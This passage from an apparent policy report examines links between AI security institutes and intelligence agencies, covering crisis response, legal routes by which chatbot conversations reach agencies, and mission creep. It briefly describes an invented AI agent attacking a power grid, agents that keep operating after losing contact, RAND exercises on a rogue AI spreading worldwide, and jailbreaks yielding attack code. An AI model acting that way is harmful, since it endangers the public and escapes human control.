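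*Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that agencies can already pass threat intelligence to AI companies without a new institution. CSET also accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it would expose sources or methods. A standing link may not help much with that, since an agency that will not risk an informant by briefing a company may be just as reluctant to brief a laboratory in the Commerce Department. It is also unclear how much of the threat is secret. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, Horne said that new models were "not finding new attacks" but exposing more vulnerabilities, according to Radio Royal's *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*. If so, much of the defence is ordinary patching, which a civilian agency can organise in the open.

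The shortage of cleared people is easier to demonstrate. O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, found that the US government has too few AI security specialists for a crisis and cannot bring in outsiders quickly enough. They note that federal hiring typically takes months, while days matter in an emergency. Pay makes the shortage worse, because federal salaries top out at around $250,000, a fraction of what private AI firms offer, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Jessica Ji of CSET told Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that CAISI is short of computing power as well as technical staff.

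But people with security clearances need not work for the agency whose secrets they see. Rosen and Covino propose a reserve corps of experts whom the government has already vetted and can call up at short notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Many of these centres depend on the Defense Department, so they are not wholly civilian, but they show that an institute could get a secure room from somewhere other than the NSA.

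The premise about authority is the weakest of the four. CAISI, which Congress has never established in law, cannot order anyone to do anything, and the NSA cannot order a company to withdraw a commercial model. The Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Mythos and Fable. Intelligence agencies can collect information abroad and, together with the military, disrupt an attacker's servers. These powers help in some emergencies but not in others, such as when an American company's own model malfunctions. The Future Society, a policy group, argues that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. If that is right, CAISI and an intelligence agency would both still lack clear instructions after being linked.

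Intelligence agencies have constant practice at working around the clock. Horne said Britain faces four nationally significant cyber attacks a week, most of them from hostile states, according to Computer Weekly. A testing laboratory has no comparable routine. But CISA, a civilian agency in the United States, also runs operations day and night. It held two exercises on AI incidents in 2024, and Egan and colleagues list the NSA, the FBI, the DNI's office, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants in the first. Jen Easterly, its director at the time, told Axios for *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) that "no single entity" had all the information needed to manage AI risks. She was arguing for sharing information, with a civilian agency as the host. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends another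 option, which is to give an enlarged CAISI its own emergency-response branch, although that branch would still coordinate with the intelligence community.

### Why supporters would not wait

Emergency services prepare for events whose timing and form they cannot predict. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early paper on the subject, borrows from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning for this reason. Supporters of close ties think early preparation matters even more for AI, because the next dangerous capability may not resemble the last one. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) expect later risks to be harder to handle ad hoc.

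Hersman writes that "effective crisis response shouldn't be improvised" and uses biology as an example. Cyber attacks are common, so companies and officials have had years to work out how to warn each other. They have no equivalent channel for biological attacks, which are rare. The law also discourages companies from speaking up. If a developer finds that its model can help someone make a weapon, the finding itself may be controlled information under export law, and sharing it with the wrong person could bring civil or criminal penalties. Lawyers can fix this with an agreement that specifies who may receive what, but there probably won't be time to write one during a crisis.

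However, a government could prepare for a crisis without a permanent link. Rosen and Covino also propose an emergency council that would meet only when an incident passed a set level of severity. A government could sign the agreements, give staff security clearances, rehearse once or twice a year, and otherwise leave the institute alone. Hersman prefers a standing body because, she argues, people communicate well in a crisis when they are used to doing so every week. That is plausible, but she does not compare a standing body with one that meets only in emergencies.

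### An invented crisis, hour by hour

RAND, a research organisation, runs exercises in which participants play senior US security officials facing a sudden AI crisis. The following invented example is similar, and shows how supporters of close ties think an emergency could go. Someone has used an AI agent to attack an American power company, and nobody knows which model the agent runs on.

| Hour | What happens | What the institute knows | What the agency knows | What is lost if they cannot speak |
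|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three substations shut down and 200,000 homes lose power | Nothing; its staff are asleep | A hostile group's servers became busy an hour ago | The company spends the night looking for faulty equipment |
| 3 | Investigators find software that changes its method whenever they block it | This is probably an AI agent, and it will try again within minutes | The group has never shown this much skill | Investigators plan for human attackers; the agency suspects that a stronger state has taken over |
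| 8 | The White House asks which model it is | The agent behaves like two models it has tested: an American commercial one and a foreign one that anyone can download | The group downloaded a foreign model last month | Neither can name the model alone, so nobody knows whether a developer could cut the attacker off |
| 14 | Officials consider ordering the American model offline | Other power companies are using that model to find and fix their own flaws | Its evidence points to the foreign model, but few officials may read the report | The government disables a defensive tool and the attack continues |
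| 20 | The group chooses a second target | Which defences stopped similar agents in tests | The second company's name, from a source it must protect | The company gets a warning without a remedy, or no warning at all |
| 30 | Military hackers prepare to shut down the group's server | Agents like this one can keep working after they lose contact | Where the server is and how to reach it | The hackers cut off the controller and leave the agents running inside the grid |

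The example is contrived because it gives the agency and the institute half of every answer each. In a real attack, the agency might know nothing useful, or the institute might never have tested the model. Egan and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether a cyber or biological incident involves AI. They recall that Microsoft was wrong at first about how Chinese state-backed hackers had broken into its cloud in 2023.

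At hours 0 and 3, CISA could do most of what is needed if it could reach someone at the institute. From hour 8 onwards, however, the missing information comes from foreign intelligence, which no civilian body could supply. The intelligence agency, in turn, would misread the attack without the institute's test results.

The two bodies need to exchange very little information. They need to share which model the group downloaded and which defences work, and nobody needs the public's conversations with a chatbot. If the evidence had pointed to the American model, someone would have had to search its account records, but the developer could have done that itself and reported only the suspicious accounts. The example therefore supports a fast and trusted channel between the two bodies, but gives much less support to shared databases or a shared chain of command.

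### Unprepared governments and emergency powers

Part of the case for close ties is aimed at people who care about civil liberties. A government that understands an attack can act against the accounts, companies or machines involved, but a frightened one that understands very little is more likely to restrict everyone. On this view, privacy campaigners who keep the institute away from the agencies may bring about a worse intrusion later.

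Egan and colleagues come close to saying this. They argue that officials who can see new capabilities coming can avoid "sweeping restrictions", and that a well-rehearsed response would keep a single setback from causing panic. Their main concern is that panic would damage the AI industry, as the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents damaged nuclear power, but the same reasoning applies to surveillance and censorship. Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* also calls panic and overreaction "live risks" after Mythos. The conceivable responses vary widely. According to 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, which relays a Vox report, RAND researchers have examined last-resort measures against a rogue AI that had spread around the world, from shutting down the internet to setting off a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, which would disable electronics.

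The best-known precedent only partly supports the case for close ties. Congress passed the Patriot Act, later the basis for the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Surprise did lead to sweeping powers, but the United States already had some of the largest intelligence agencies in the world, so having powerful agencies did not prevent this. Supporters can answer that those agencies had failed to share what they knew, and that closer ties are meant to correct that failure.

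Preparation can also be intrusive. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that in February 2025 China added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as emergencies that require "mass monitoring and prevention". A government with such a plan is better prepared, but its citizens may have less privacy. Whether preparation protects liberty depends on what officials write into the plan. Supporters of close ties are right to ask for narrow measures agreed in calm conditions, but a close tie to an intelligence agency does not guarantee that the measures will be narrow.

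### An institute that nobody has to heed

Supporters' last argument is that powerful partners would get decision-makers to listen to an institute. An institute can do excellent tests and still make no difference if decision-makers do not consult it. Supporters' main example is CAISI's experience in 2026.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable, the government forced the company to take Fable and Mythos offline. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game", in which officials and the company improvised the rules without a shared account of the facts. The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

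Transformer found that CAISI played only a peripheral part in these decisions. Officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the Anthropic model could do, and he held technical meetings with the company and the administration. But the outcome depended on a contest among people the president listens to, including David Sacks; Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff; and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Wiles and Bessent pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while an official at the National Economic Council pushed for terms that suited the industry. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, formally decided to block the models, but CAISI's testers still had little say.

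This is good evidence that CAISI lacked influence, but it does not show that an intelligence partner would have given it any. None of the people Transformer names as shaping the decisions held an intelligence post. They mattered because they were close to the president or ran a large department. CAISI was already working with the NSA through the TRAINS Taskforce, and this seems to have won it little attention.

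Britain looks like a better example, since AISI has closer links to GCHQ and more influence, but nobody can tell how much the links contribute to that influence. There are only two institutes to compare, and they differ in many other ways. AISI is much larger and better funded than CAISI, and it can reach the prime minister through its chief technology officer. Companies may also listen to AISI simply because it finds more. The documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic list AISI's discoveries include none from CAISI.

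Influence could instead come from law and money. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI, and a narrower bill would give it a permanent legal basis. Neither requires an intelligence partner, but both must pass a Congress that has so far been slow to act.

An institute that gains influence through the intelligence agencies may also no longer be able to tell the public what it advised. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the question of who may use powerful models as moving out of open politics and into national security. Five Democratic senators asked the administration in August which agencies would make these decisions, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier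 AI Models* (2026). They wanted a public framework and an unclassified reply, with a classified annex only if necessary.

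## What data could reach an intelligence agency, and by what route

Supporters of close ties usually think of sharing as passing on test scores and warnings, while critics are thinking of chat logs. American law treats these kinds of data very differently. An agency can also get some of the most sensitive data without going through an AI institute, so for some kinds of data the link adds little to the agency's access.

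The grid below sets five kinds of data against five routes. Evaluation results are the scores and findings from tests. Model telemetry means automatic measurements of how people use a released model and how it behaves, from overall totals to individual records. User data means prompts, outputs, uploaded files and account details. "Documented" means that public evidence shows the data reaching an American intelligence agency or a test that one takes part in. "Lawful" means that the law appears to allow the transfer, but public evidence is missing or does not identify an intelligence agency as the recipient. "Speculative" means that the transfer would need a new agreement, an untested reading of the law or a sharp change in company practice.

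| Data | Joint testing | Voluntary disclosure | Incident report | Legal compulsion | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Documented | Lawful | Speculative | Speculative; the Pentagon threatened it in February 2026 | Documented; agencies have used Claude since 2024 |
| Evaluation results | Documented | Documented; companies publish some | Lawful | Speculative | Lawful, as part of a supply contract |
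| Developer logs | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful; format undecided | Speculative | Speculative |
| Model telemetry | Lawful as totals | Lawful as totals | Lawful as totals | Lawful for a target's account | Lawful through a broker |
| User data | Speculative | Lawful in an emergency | Lawful in narrow cases | Documented for an FBI criminal warrant; lawful under Section 702 | Speculative for chats; documented for location and browsing data |

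### What testers see

A model has no public users before its release, so a tester has no public conversations to obtain. An evaluator types prompts and reads the answers, and the resulting records describe the model and the evaluator's own work. Testing also carries a risk for the agency, because a developer that hosts the test could learn from the agency's prompts what the agency is worried about. This is one reason to test in a classified environment.

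Trump's Executive Order 14409 provides for access to models, not logs, and protects companies' secrets without mentioning users' privacy. Two general clauses near the end preserve each agency's existing legal authority and specify that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The NSA's surveillance powers are therefore unchanged, and a chatbot user could not sue under the order.

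After a model's release, it is harder to keep testing separate from user data. CAISI's agreements allow further testing once a model is on sale, when the company has users. An evaluator might reasonably ask how often a particular jailbreak has worked in practice. The company could answer with a total, such as 400 attempts last month, or with the 400 individual records, which would include information about people. Deleting the names might not protect them much, because language models can identify people from the substance and style of what they write. Just Security describes studies in which AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and re-identified some participants in a set of redacted interviews.

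Developer logs can also contain personal data. A log of an AI agent's work may include everything the agent read, such as a customer's emails if it was sorting their inbox. Logs of purely internal tests are safer, though they can still involve outsiders if an agent ends up on a real website.

### What a company may disclose by choice

*18 U.S.C. § 2702 Voluntary Disclosure of Customer Communications Or Records* (U.S. Code, 2023), part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, by default bars companies that offer the public an electronic communication service or remote computing from knowingly divulging the contents of their users' communications "to any person or entity". It has no general exemption for government testers, so a company covered by the Act cannot give CAISI its users' chats just because CAISI would find them useful.

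The most relevant exception here covers emergencies. In the current wording on FindLaw, a provider may disclose the contents of communications to "a governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Suppose a filter or an employee notices a conversation in which a user describes a plan to attack a school the next morning. If the company decides that the danger seems real and urgent, it can send the relevant messages to the authorities without a judge's prior approval. The police are the obvious recipient, but "a governmental entity" is broad enough to include the NSA or CAISI. The company may share only the communications that relate to the emergency, and the exception does not require it to disclose anything.

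Another exception in the U.S. Code (2010) allows disclosure where necessary to protect the provider's own "rights or property". A company under attack could use this to share an intruder's messages, but it would be much harder to stretch it to cover a user who has merely asked worrying questions.

All of this assumes that the Act covers chatbots, which no court has settled. Congress wrote it for services such as email and remote data processing, and divided providers into electronic communication services and remote computing services. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, rejects the argument that a person typing to a machine is not communicating with anybody. Courts have treated messages between a visitor and a website's computer as electronic communications for over 20 years, and they have treated search queries as contents. Pfefferkorn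 concludes that prompts and the model's replies both qualify. Lawyers on a panel covered in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots probably fall into both provider categories.

A more serious doubt about whether the Act covers chatbots is that its protection for remote computing applies only to material the provider holds solely for storage or processing, and some AI companies also use conversations to train models. In 2024, a California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta, which use customers' content for their own business purposes. The two companies took the dispute to the state's Supreme Court, where they maintained that the Act's privacy protections are not ambiguous, according to MLex's *Snap, Meta say defense lawyers, professors misinterpret Stored Communications Act* (2025). If courts accepted the appeals court's reasoning for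 AI companies, the Act's ban on disclosure would no longer apply to the chats. A company could then choose to give them to an agency even without an emergency, limited only by its own promises and other privacy laws.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's policy is to disclose user content to law enforcement only "in response to a valid warrant or equivalent", as Pfefferkorn quotes it. The policy also requires that a demand unambiguously identify the user's account. xAI's policy is looser because it also mentions subpoenas and court orders, and a subpoena does not usually need a judge's approval. Pfefferkorn calls the number of demands OpenAI receives tiny for a company whose weekly users exceed a tenth of the world's population.

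Anthropic's privacy policy permits disclosure to government authorities. The policy came up in the criminal case of Brad Heppner, a former company chairman who had entered reports into Claude to prepare material for his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover these exchanges, according to Futurism. The ruling shows that a conversation that seems private may have little special legal protection, though it concerned a defendant's own documents and gave intelligence agencies no new access.

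A company's transparency report can show roughly how often the government asks for data, but it is a poor guide to intelligence demands. American law lets companies publish the number of national security demands only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 249, so a company reporting that range could have received 200 demands or none.

### Most flagged users would be harmless

A company must find a dangerous user among all its users before it can warn anyone about them. The following invented figures show why this is difficult.

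Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in a million is a real threat, which makes 1,200 dangerous people. The company runs an impressive filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. It correctly flags 1,080 people and misses 120, but it also flags about 120,000 harmless people. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 121,000 people it flags are threats.

The filter is still useful. A flagged person is nearly 9,000 times more likely to be a threat than a user picked at random, and 121,000 conversations are few enough for people to read. At five minutes each, about 250 full-time reviewers could read them in a week. If the reviewers cleared 99% of the harmless people and kept 90% of the dangerous ones, 1,200 harmless people and 972 threats would remain. Nearly half of the remaining referrals would be justified.

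The effect on civil liberties therefore depends on the stage at which the company tells the government. If it sends everything the filter flags, an agency will receive the private conversations of about 111 harmless people for every dangerous one. The company would also struggle to justify this under the emergency exception, because it can hardly claim a good-faith belief in an urgent danger when it knows the odds are below one in a hundred. Careful human review helps with both problems, but it requires employees to read many private conversations. There will also be pressure to report sooner, because after an attack the public will ask about the person the company missed rather than the thousands it wrongly reported.

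### Warrants for chats

The government can also require companies to hand over data. In an ordinary criminal investigation, an agent gets a warrant by showing a judge probable cause. Homeland Security investigators served one on OpenAI in 2025, when they knew certain prompts and answers but not who had written the prompts, and asked it to identify the account. Later the FBI used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The FBI is both a police force and a member of the American intelligence community, so user data has already reached an agency that does intelligence work. But the FBI obtained the data in a criminal case with a judge's approval, and neither warrant needed CAISI's help.

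Pfefferkorn worries that the OpenAI warrant could lead to broader requests. If OpenAI can find the one account that typed a certain prompt, it can presumably list every account that typed it. Google received similar requests for everyone whose phone had been in a certain place. After it began to comply, these requests grew to more than a quarter of all its American warrants, and Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

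AI companies are less able than encrypted messaging services to limit the data they can hand over. Signal encrypts messages so that it cannot read them, and when it received a subpoena in October, it could supply only the date an account was created and when it last connected. An ordinary chatbot has to process readable text to answer a question. The company's main protection is to delete conversations early, so that it no longer has them to hand over.

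### How Section 702 reaches AI companies

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives intelligence agencies a more powerful route. Congress added it in 2008 so that they could obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each person. The process has several steps:

1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification, which sets out how agencies will choose targets, handle what they collect and search it.
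2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews these procedures and may approve them for up to a year. It does not approve individual targets.
3. The agencies choose targets, who must be non-Americans reasonably believed to be outside the United States. They designate them by details such as an email address or phone number.
4. The government sends a company a directive, which the company must obey or challenge before the same court.
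5. The agencies store the results, which they can later search, including for information about Americans.

Section 702 surveillance had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FISA court has approved collection on terrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade, according to *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. These categories are broad, but they do not give agencies general permission to study how people use AI.

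A Section 702 directive can only go to an "electronic communication service provider". The definition includes the two kinds of provider in the Stored Communications Act, so if Pfefferkorn is right about that Act, the main chatbot companies are almost certainly covered. Pervaiz (2026) notes more generally that these 1980s definitions still shape Section 702. Pfefferkorn's reading would therefore protect users from voluntary disclosure but expose foreign users to compelled disclosure.

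A company could once have had a reasonable chance of disputing its status as a provider. In 2022, the surveillance court ruled that a company, whose name is secret, did not count as a provider for one of its services, and a review court agreed in 2023 (emptywheel's *FISC Rules That [Redacted] Is Not Subject to FISA 702* (2023)). The law firm ZwillGen concluded that a company had a better chance if its service did not help users send or receive communications, or if it was outside the two older categories and lacked technical access to communications.

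In April 2024, Congress closed much of that gap by extending the definition to any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It excluded only hotels and other public accommodation facilities, dwellings, community facilities and food service establishments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). An AI company fits none of these exclusions, so its servers would probably bring it within the 2024 wording even if a court decided that chatbots fell outside the 1986 Act. The wording could also cover a data centre that hosts a model for someone else.

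Suppose an agency is following a suspected weapons dealer in another country who uses an American chatbot. It could send the company a directive for the account linked to his email address and receive his prompts, the chatbot's answers and perhaps the files he uploaded. The law forbids the agency to target an American's account this way. When Americans email a target, the agency collects those messages too, but this is less likely to happen with a chatbot because most conversations have only one human participant. An American's information would more often arrive because the target had pasted it in, for example when asking for a summary of an email from a supplier in Ohio.

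Directives are secret, so the public cannot tell whether an AI company has received one for its chatbot. The grid marks this flow as lawful but not documented because the legal basis looks strong.

### What Congress did about Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Critics in both parties wanted agents to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. Intelligence officials replied that a warrant requirement would make the tool less effective. After plans for an 18-month and a five-year extension collapsed, Trump signed a short extension to 30 April (Associated Press, *Trump signs bill extending controversial surveillance powers until April 30*, 2026).

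On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the section until 2029. The bill added some controls on FBI searches but no warrant requirement, and Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. The Senate sent back a 45-day extension instead, which the House passed 261 to 111, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House's longer bill. Six days later the House rejected another short extension, 218 to 198. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that Democrats had objected to Bill Pulte, then the acting Director of National Intelligence.

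Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but collection continued. The surveillance court had approved a new certification on 17 March, although it found problems with the FBI's search filters. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain valid until they expire, and that the court can still hold companies in contempt for disobeying them. Companies that comply also keep their protection from lawsuits. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Clayton, Pulte's successor, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a prompt renewal because companies might begin refusing to comply.

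By early December, Congress had not renewed the section. Supporters hoped to add it to the annual defence bill, and a coalition of more than two dozen groups asked congressional leaders to prevent this. If nothing changes, the current approval runs out on 17 March 2027. The government would then generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Two senior Republican senators have suggested that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap.

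One Senate bill would require a warrant for searches about Americans and narrow the definition of a provider. EPIC, a Washington privacy group, likewise asks Congress to revise the definition in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*. For AI companies, the definition matters more than the warrant requirement because it determines whether they can receive a directive. The warrant requirement would not protect foreign users.

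### Buying what others collect

The data that agencies buy from brokers without a warrant goes well beyond the location records from the prayer app. The Defense Intelligence Agency has received location data from smartphones, including some in the United States. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by more than 100 billion records a day. According to Just Security, these records in some cases included people's browsing histories and the contents of their communications.

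None of this shows that AI companies sell conversations, and the Stored Communications Act would forbid the companies it covers from selling their contents. The Act gives less protection to customer records, such as when someone logged in and for how long. A provider may not simply give these records to the government, but it may give them to a private buyer, who can resell them. Chats could also leak through other businesses. A browser extension can read what its user types, and a small company that builds an app on another company's model may keep its own copies. A broker's traffic records could show that a person visited a chatbot's website every night at 2 a.m., even if the text was encrypted.

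In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up. The executive branch's framework, issued the same year, calls for extra care with "sensitive" purchased data but lets each agency decide what is sensitive, including whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information.

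### Incident reports that contain transcripts

Incident reports are the route that the new American arrangements are most likely to widen. The Super Intelligence Force is designing a system for them, which Clayton has called a central priority, but the Force has not said how much detail it wants. MeriTalk describes the planned process as timely and comprehensive, and a comprehensive report could easily include a transcript.

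A transcript could enter such a report without anyone intending to spy. Suppose a user finds a jailbreak that makes a model write working attack code. The company's security staff pull up the conversation to see what happened, and they paste it into their report because that is the quickest way to explain the problem. The official who receives the report forwards it to the NSA, which can best judge the code. The conversation may also contain the user's name, employer and earlier questions on unrelated subjects.

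The company would need a legal basis to include a user's conversation in a report. The emergency exception would apply if somebody's life were in danger, and the exception for the provider's rights or property might apply if the user had attacked the company itself. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives companies another basis for sharing threat information, with rules on removing personal details first. Many reports would not need a transcript, because an engineer can usually describe the jailbreak, reproduce it from a test account and send that version instead.

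Reports about a company's own tests raise fewer problems, because the logs record the company's agents and not its customers. If reporting becomes mandatory, as Clayton has suggested it might, what companies must report will matter more than the fact that they must report. They could disclose that a jailbreak happened while maintaining strong privacy, but this would be much harder if they had to preserve and submit every related log.

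### The British routes

Britain's rules on voluntary disclosure are looser in one respect. Under section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, anyone may disclose information to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ to help it carry out its functions, even without an emergency, and doing so does not breach a duty of confidence. Data protection law still applies to whoever discloses personal data. The agency may use the information for any of its other functions, which is close to the opposite of purpose limitation. AISI, like a company, could presumably use this provision. To compel access, GCHQ relies on warrants under the Investigatory Powers Act, which also has a separate warrant system for large datasets in which most people are of no intelligence interest. Since the leading chatbot companies are American, British authorities may need an order that is effective in the United States. An agreement in force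 since 2022 lets them send orders directly to American providers in serious criminal cases, and the Stored Communications Act has a matching exception for such foreign orders.

### What the institute adds

Warrants, Section 702 directives, data purchases and emergency disclosures do not depend on an AI institute. If Congress abolished CAISI, the FBI could still get a warrant for someone's chats and the NSA could still collect a foreign target's. CAISI mainly adds early access to models and a share in the test results, and neither needs to include information about the public. Incident reporting does not depend on CAISI either, since the Super Intelligence Force is designing it.

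The published American documents, CAISI's announcement of its agreements and Executive Order 14409, do not show an institute passing user data to an intelligence agency, and neither does the little that is public about AISI's partnership with the NCSC. This is only weak reassurance, because announcements and orders describe what officials plan to do rather than what they later shared, and a transfer during a classified test could stay secret for years.

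An institute could still lead companies to share more data through habit. Engineers who speak to the same officials every week will find it easier to send an extra file and harder to refuse a request for one. In the United States, Clayton, who heads the new reporting effort, also has unusual leverage. He leads the Force that wants companies to volunteer more about their incidents, and as Director of National Intelligence he is one of the two officials who issue the directives that compel companies to hand over data under Section 702.

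## Whether a civilian mandate survives the link

An institute that never passes on anyone's chats could still lose most of its civilian work if its staff spent a little more time each year on an intelligence agency's questions. No minister or legislator would have to choose that result. Critics call this mission creep. Defenders reply that governments often revise their agencies' remits, and that a body set up in 2023 to study a fast-moving technology ought to change.

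### Telling drift from decision

Both sides can be right, about different changes. Mission creep is the gradual use of a body, power or dataset for purposes beyond those for which someone approved it, without a fresh public decision. Three questions help to identify it:

1. What purpose did ministers or legislators originally approve?
2. Has the body's actual work moved beyond that purpose?
3. If so, did someone with authority over the mandate announce the change clearly enough for outsiders to object?

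Mission creep is a gradual change in an institute's work that nobody announces. If the change is announced, the government has changed the mission openly. The change may still be a bad one, but critics then have to argue about its merits. Giving the same work a new name is only relabelling. A sudden, unannounced order isn't creep, because it isn't gradual, but it leaves the public no better off.

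The test works best on narrow mandates. An office told to study "security risks" can take on almost any new project without exceeding its mandate, so it will rarely fail the test, even if its work no longer resembles what its founders intended.

### How a mandate drifts

Money is the simplest way the link could weaken a civilian mandate. A small institute needs secure rooms and expensive computing, and an intelligence agency that provides them will naturally do so for the tests it wants. CAISI's reported funding comes from Congress and a federal technology fund, not from an intelligence agency. But Transformer reports that a House spending ceiling limits a proposed increase to $20 million, and that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State. A move to the Department of War would probably end CAISI's civilian character, though Congress would have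 to make that decision publicly.

Seconded staff can change an institute's priorities without anyone giving an order. People look for the dangers they know, and an engineer who has spent ten years on hacking will think of hacking before a model that gives women worse medical advice. Seconded staff also have an old employer to return to and may not want to annoy it. AISI's choice of a former GCHQ official as interim director fits this pattern only loosely, because the official had left GCHQ and ministers had narrowed AISI's remit seven months earlier.

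A stronger partner directs an institute's work through urgent requests. Suppose an institute can run 20 evaluations a year, and an intelligence agency asks for 3 urgent ones in the first year, 6 in the second and 12 in the third, each time with a good reason. By the third year, the institute's own programme has shrunk from 17 evaluations to 8, although its mandate hasn't changed. American states opened fusion centres after 9/11 to share counter-terrorism intelligence, and these similarly took on ordinary crime because local police had more use for that.

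Classification makes this harder to see. Once a test relies on secret material, its results usually become secret too. The institute then also needs more staff with security clearances, many of whom will come from defence and intelligence. Outsiders can see that the institute publishes less, but they cannot tell whether it is doing less civilian work or has merely stopped publishing it.

### What changed at the British institute

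Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". eWeek contrasted this with the institute's launch in November 2023, when its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms.

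Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute had never done much about bias, and Kyle was mainly changing the written remit to match its existing work. The remit still matters, because staff use it to plan new work and outsiders use it to hold the institute to account.

The institute's remit still covered dangers from the models themselves. Ten days after the Munich speech, the government told the Commons that risks might come from AI models as well as from the people who misuse them (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). In a letter of the same date, Kyle (2025) explained the new name to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He had told the Munich conference before he told the committee, and Parliament did not vote. But the change of mission was open,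 because he had announced what the institute would stop doing.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that the defence partnership marks a turn towards using advanced AI in the military and security services. The government had described the partnership as a way to assess risks, so AI Now was predicting mission creep more than reporting it.

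The best candidate for actual drift emerged in April 2026. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, citing Axios, reports that Britain's intelligence services had access to Mythos through AISI. Anthropic had limited the model to around 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. The public record does not show whether intelligence officers were helping AISI test Mythos or using it for their own operations. Helping with tests would fall within the cooperation with the "national security community" that Kyle had announced. Operational use would mean that intelligence agencies were getting the model through AISI's permission to test it, which nobody had announced.

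AISI has since moved to another department. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department, as Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reports. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* puts AISI in the Cabinet Office, which also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service. AISI therefore shares a department with officials whose work is easier when AISI's findings are reassuring. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page still describes its mission broadly, as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", without limiting this to security.

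### What changed at the American one

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American AI Safety Institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". Announcing the change of direction, he complained of "censorship and regulations" and told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons. He also told it to work with the intelligence community and lead "unclassified evaluations" of threats to national security.

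Eleven months later, CAISI's agreements with developers also provided for testing in classified environments. NIST announced this extension of the work publicly too, which allowed Edwards (2026) to report it in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The Commerce Department made the work less open by removing the section on the agreements from its website.

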